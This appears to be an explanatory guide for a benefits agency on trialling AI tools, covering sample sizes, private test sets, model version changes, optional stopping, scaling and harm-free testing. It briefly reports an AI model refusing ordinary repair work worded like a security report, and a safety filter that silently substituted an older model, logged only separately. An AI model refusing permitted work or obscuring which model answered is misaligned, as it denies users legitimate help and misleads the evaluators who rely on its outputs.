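Halving the saving that a trial is meant to detect quadruples the number of claims it needs. A 25-week trial would probably outlast the model it was testing, so the agency should either not try to measure very small savings or wait for a model that might produce larger ones.

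A trial that is too small can miss a real benefit or exaggerate it. If the tool saves 1.5 hours and the agency tests only 44 claims per group, the agency would have about a 29% chance of detecting the saving. Only a measured saving of more than about 2.1 hours would count as clear evidence, so a trial that detected the saving would overstate it.

The agency can shorten the trial by using the caseworkers' estimates to allow for some claims being harder than others, as Becker and colleagues did with their programmers' estimates. If the caseworkers' estimates explain half the variation in how long claims take, the agency needs only about 88 claims per group to detect a saving of 1.5 hours.

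The agency should also decide beforehand what it will do with the result. With 175 claims per group and no such adjustment, the margin of error is about one hour either way. The managers could expand the trial if the measured saving is more than an hour, and stop if it is less than half an hour, since a true saving of 1.5 hours would then be unlikely. If it falls in between, they would wait for the next model.

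### Building a private test set

Trials on live claims are too slow to repeat for every new model, so the agency also needs a set of closed cases that it can rerun in a day or two. General test scores are a poor substitute. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them led its general index of AI ability.

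The agency could begin with 200 files chosen at random from recently closed claims. It should add some especially difficult ones, such as those where an appeal overturned the first decision. Sarma and colleagues say that AI often gets close to the maximum score on leading public tests within two years of their release, and a set of only ordinary claims could become too easy just as quickly.

Before any AI processes the files, two senior caseworkers agree on the right answer for each one and on what counts as a serious mistake. If they can't agree on a file, that file is a bad test of accuracy, though it could show whether AI detects that a claim is doubtful.

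The agency then divides the files into a practice set and a locked set. The trial team can use the practice files as often as it likes to improve its instructions to the AI. It uses the locked files only when a decision depends on the result. Otherwise the team will gradually fit its instructions to those files, and the score will rise even if the AI gets no better at new claims.

To keep the files private, the contract should stop the supplier from storing them or training on them, and only a few people should be able to open the locked set. Staff should remove applicants' names and never paste a file into a public chatbot or use one as an example in a presentation.

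None of this guarantees that a file stays out of training data, so the agency should add newly closed claims every month. If a model does much better on old files than on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have been trained on the old ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend monthly updates and strict control over who can see the questions.

The agency also has to know which AI produced each answer. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 under the same name with extra safeguards. Mercor, which publishes AI benchmarks, found that the model's score for diagnosing software faults fell from 70% to 50%, while its scores on building software connections and on office tasks hardly changed. A customer who had tested only the first release could have relied on an ability that had since got much worse.

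Sometimes a different model answers the request. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Fable 5's safety filter flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead. A benefits file that describes violence or drug use might also trigger a filter, so the agency should record refusals and substitutions as well as right and wrong answers.

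### Retrying ideas that failed

An idea that fails on one model may work on the next. The Ruby on Rails project, which makes a popular tool for building websites, runs its own set of programming tasks on new models. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report, apparently because it mistook ordinary repair work for something dangerous. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report.

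The overall score rose only from 90% to 92%, so anyone who looked at the average could have missed this. The agency could likewise see a small rise in its average and miss that AI can now read handwritten invoices, when the inability to read them might be the only reason an earlier trial failed.

Three attempts are not many, since a model that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. Apparent progress may therefore be luck, so the agency should rerun the old model alongside the new one.

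It doesn't need to retry every failed idea. The reason for the failure shows what would have to change first:

| Why the idea failed | When to try again |
|---|---|
| AI made too many mistakes | On each new model |
| AI cost more than it saved | When the price falls below a stated level |
| Staff spent too long checking | When AI makes fewer mistakes or checking gets easier |
| The law did not allow it | When the law changes |
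| Caseworkers had no use for the result | Only if their work changes |

A rerun on 20 files takes an afternoon, so the caseworkers can go back to their queue in the meantime.

### Evidence that experimenting helps

The best evidence about this way of working comes from small businesses. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders received the same amount of training and learned about the same tools, including interviews, surveys and experiments. Half also learned to write down a theory of why their business should work, derive predictions from it and test them. The other half could use the tools however they liked.

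Founders who learned to test predictions were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their idea, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were more likely to make exactly one radical change to their business and less likely to make more than two. Their firms earned about €7,000 more on average during the study.

The effect on abandoning ideas is more convincing than the effect on revenue. Many firms earned nothing while one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successful firms could strongly influence the average. Camuffo and colleagues regard abandoning an idea as a good result because it saves money and time for better ones. That is plausible, but they followed the firms for 16 months at most, and nobody can know how the abandoned businesses would have done.

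The trials also show why sample size matters. The first had only 116 firms and found a difference of 3.5 percentage points in how often founders gave up, which could easily have been chance. Reliably detecting the later figure of 9.8 points takes about 360 firms per group, and only the four trials combined had that many.

In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed about 35,000 start-ups between 2015 and 2018. Adopting A/B testing tools was associated with 11% more page views and a 9% to 18% higher rate of new products. Younger start-ups that used the tools failed faster. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), reports that performance improved by 30% to 100% after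 a year.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the start-ups chose whether and when to adopt the tools. A company might start testing at the same time as it hires better managers or begins to grow. The large difference between the two versions is another reason not to expect any particular gain. But start-ups with more experienced managers benefited most, which suggests that testing tools aren't enough by themselves.

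Testing is useful partly because most ideas that people think are worth trying don't work. In a 2017 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experiments, and Stefan Thomke reported that about a third of the ideas tested across Microsoft had good results, a third made no difference and a third made things worse. At Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

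When good ideas are rare, a larger share of apparent successes will be false. Suppose the agency tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really save time and 90 make no difference. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real saving, the agency will find about eight of the good ideas. About 5% of the other 90 will show an effect by chance, and half of those effects will look like savings, which adds about two false successes. So about one success in five will be false. If the trials are so small that they detect only 29% of real savings, more than two successes in five will be false. It is therefore worth repeating a successful trial in a second office before changing how all six offices work.

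### Results that go out of date

Even a well-run trial describes only the tools that people used at the time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of Google's AI coding tools with 96 of the company's engineers in the summer of 2024. The tools cut the time spent on a complex task by an estimated 21% or so, with a wide margin of error. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later dates. The following year, METR's trial found a slowdown in a different setting. Neither result is a reliable guide for a manager choosing a tool in late 2026.

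The agency should therefore treat each result like its permissions to use AI, which lapse when a team switches to another model.

If a new model comes out halfway through a trial, the team should usually finish with the old one. Switching would mix two models in the same group, and nobody could tell which one had saved time. Meanwhile, somebody can run the new model on the closed files to see whether it's worth a separate trial.

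### Stopping on a good run

A team that checks its results every week and announces success as soon as they look good is more likely to be wrong, because results fluctuate and each check is another chance for a false success. If the tool makes no difference and the team checks five times at equal intervals, stopping the first time the difference passes the usual 5% test, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 14%.

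The team can avoid this by fixing the number of claims in advance and analysing the times only at the end. If it needs to be able to stop early, it can set a stricter standard for every check. With five checks, a standard of about 1.6% for each keeps the total risk near 5%.

These limits apply to declaring success. If the tool seems to be harming applicants, anyone working on the trial can pause it immediately, without waiting for statistical proof.

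### Pilots that do not scale

A tool can save its users time without helping their organisation finish more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of software tasks the firms finished did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

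Other programmers had to review the extra code, which created a queue. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. Firms weren't randomly assigned to adopt the tools, so other differences between them could have affected the results, but the review delays offer a direct explanation.

The agency could have the same problem. If AI cuts the time to prepare a claim from 10 hours to 7, caseworkers can prepare 43% more claims in the same time. But suppose a senior caseworker has to approve every claim, and the senior staff can take on only 10% more work. The agency will then finish only 10% more claims, and the rest will wait for approval. The trial might never have revealed this, because only 18 caseworkers were using the tool.

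Trial teams also have a specialist on hand and may include the caseworkers keenest on AI. The next stage should therefore put the tool in one or two whole offices with only the support every office would get. Managers should count finished claims, including those that come back on appeal, and compare the results with those from the other offices.

### Harms that must not be tested on the public

The agency should never use live claims to find out how often AI makes serious mistakes, because a wrong decision about benefits can do a lot of harm, unlike testing two button colours on a website's visitors.

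Suppose caseworkers make a serious mistake on 2% of claims, and the agency wants to know whether AI doubles that to 4%. It would need about 1,140 claims in each group, compared with the 175 it needs to detect a saving of 1.5 hours. If AI made all the decisions in one group and did double the rate, about 23 more people would suffer a serious mistake because of the experiment.

The same test on closed files harms nobody, provided the AI can't contact anyone outside the agency. The AI can work through 1,140 files much faster than caseworkers. Senior staff then read every file where the AI's answer differs from the final decision. They also read a random sample of the others, since the AI and the original caseworker could have made the same mistake.

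Closed files won't include new kinds of claims, so the agency can cover these by running AI in the background on live claims. A caseworker decides each claim without seeing the AI's answer, and a reviewer compares the two before the decision goes out. If the AI's answer reveals a mistake, the reviewer can correct it, but the AI's answer never decides a claim.

Tests of fraud defences need similar care. The agency can test whether its checks catch forged payslips by having its own staff submit invented applications, with any payment blocked. It shouldn't relax the checks for a random group of real applicants to measure losses from fraud.
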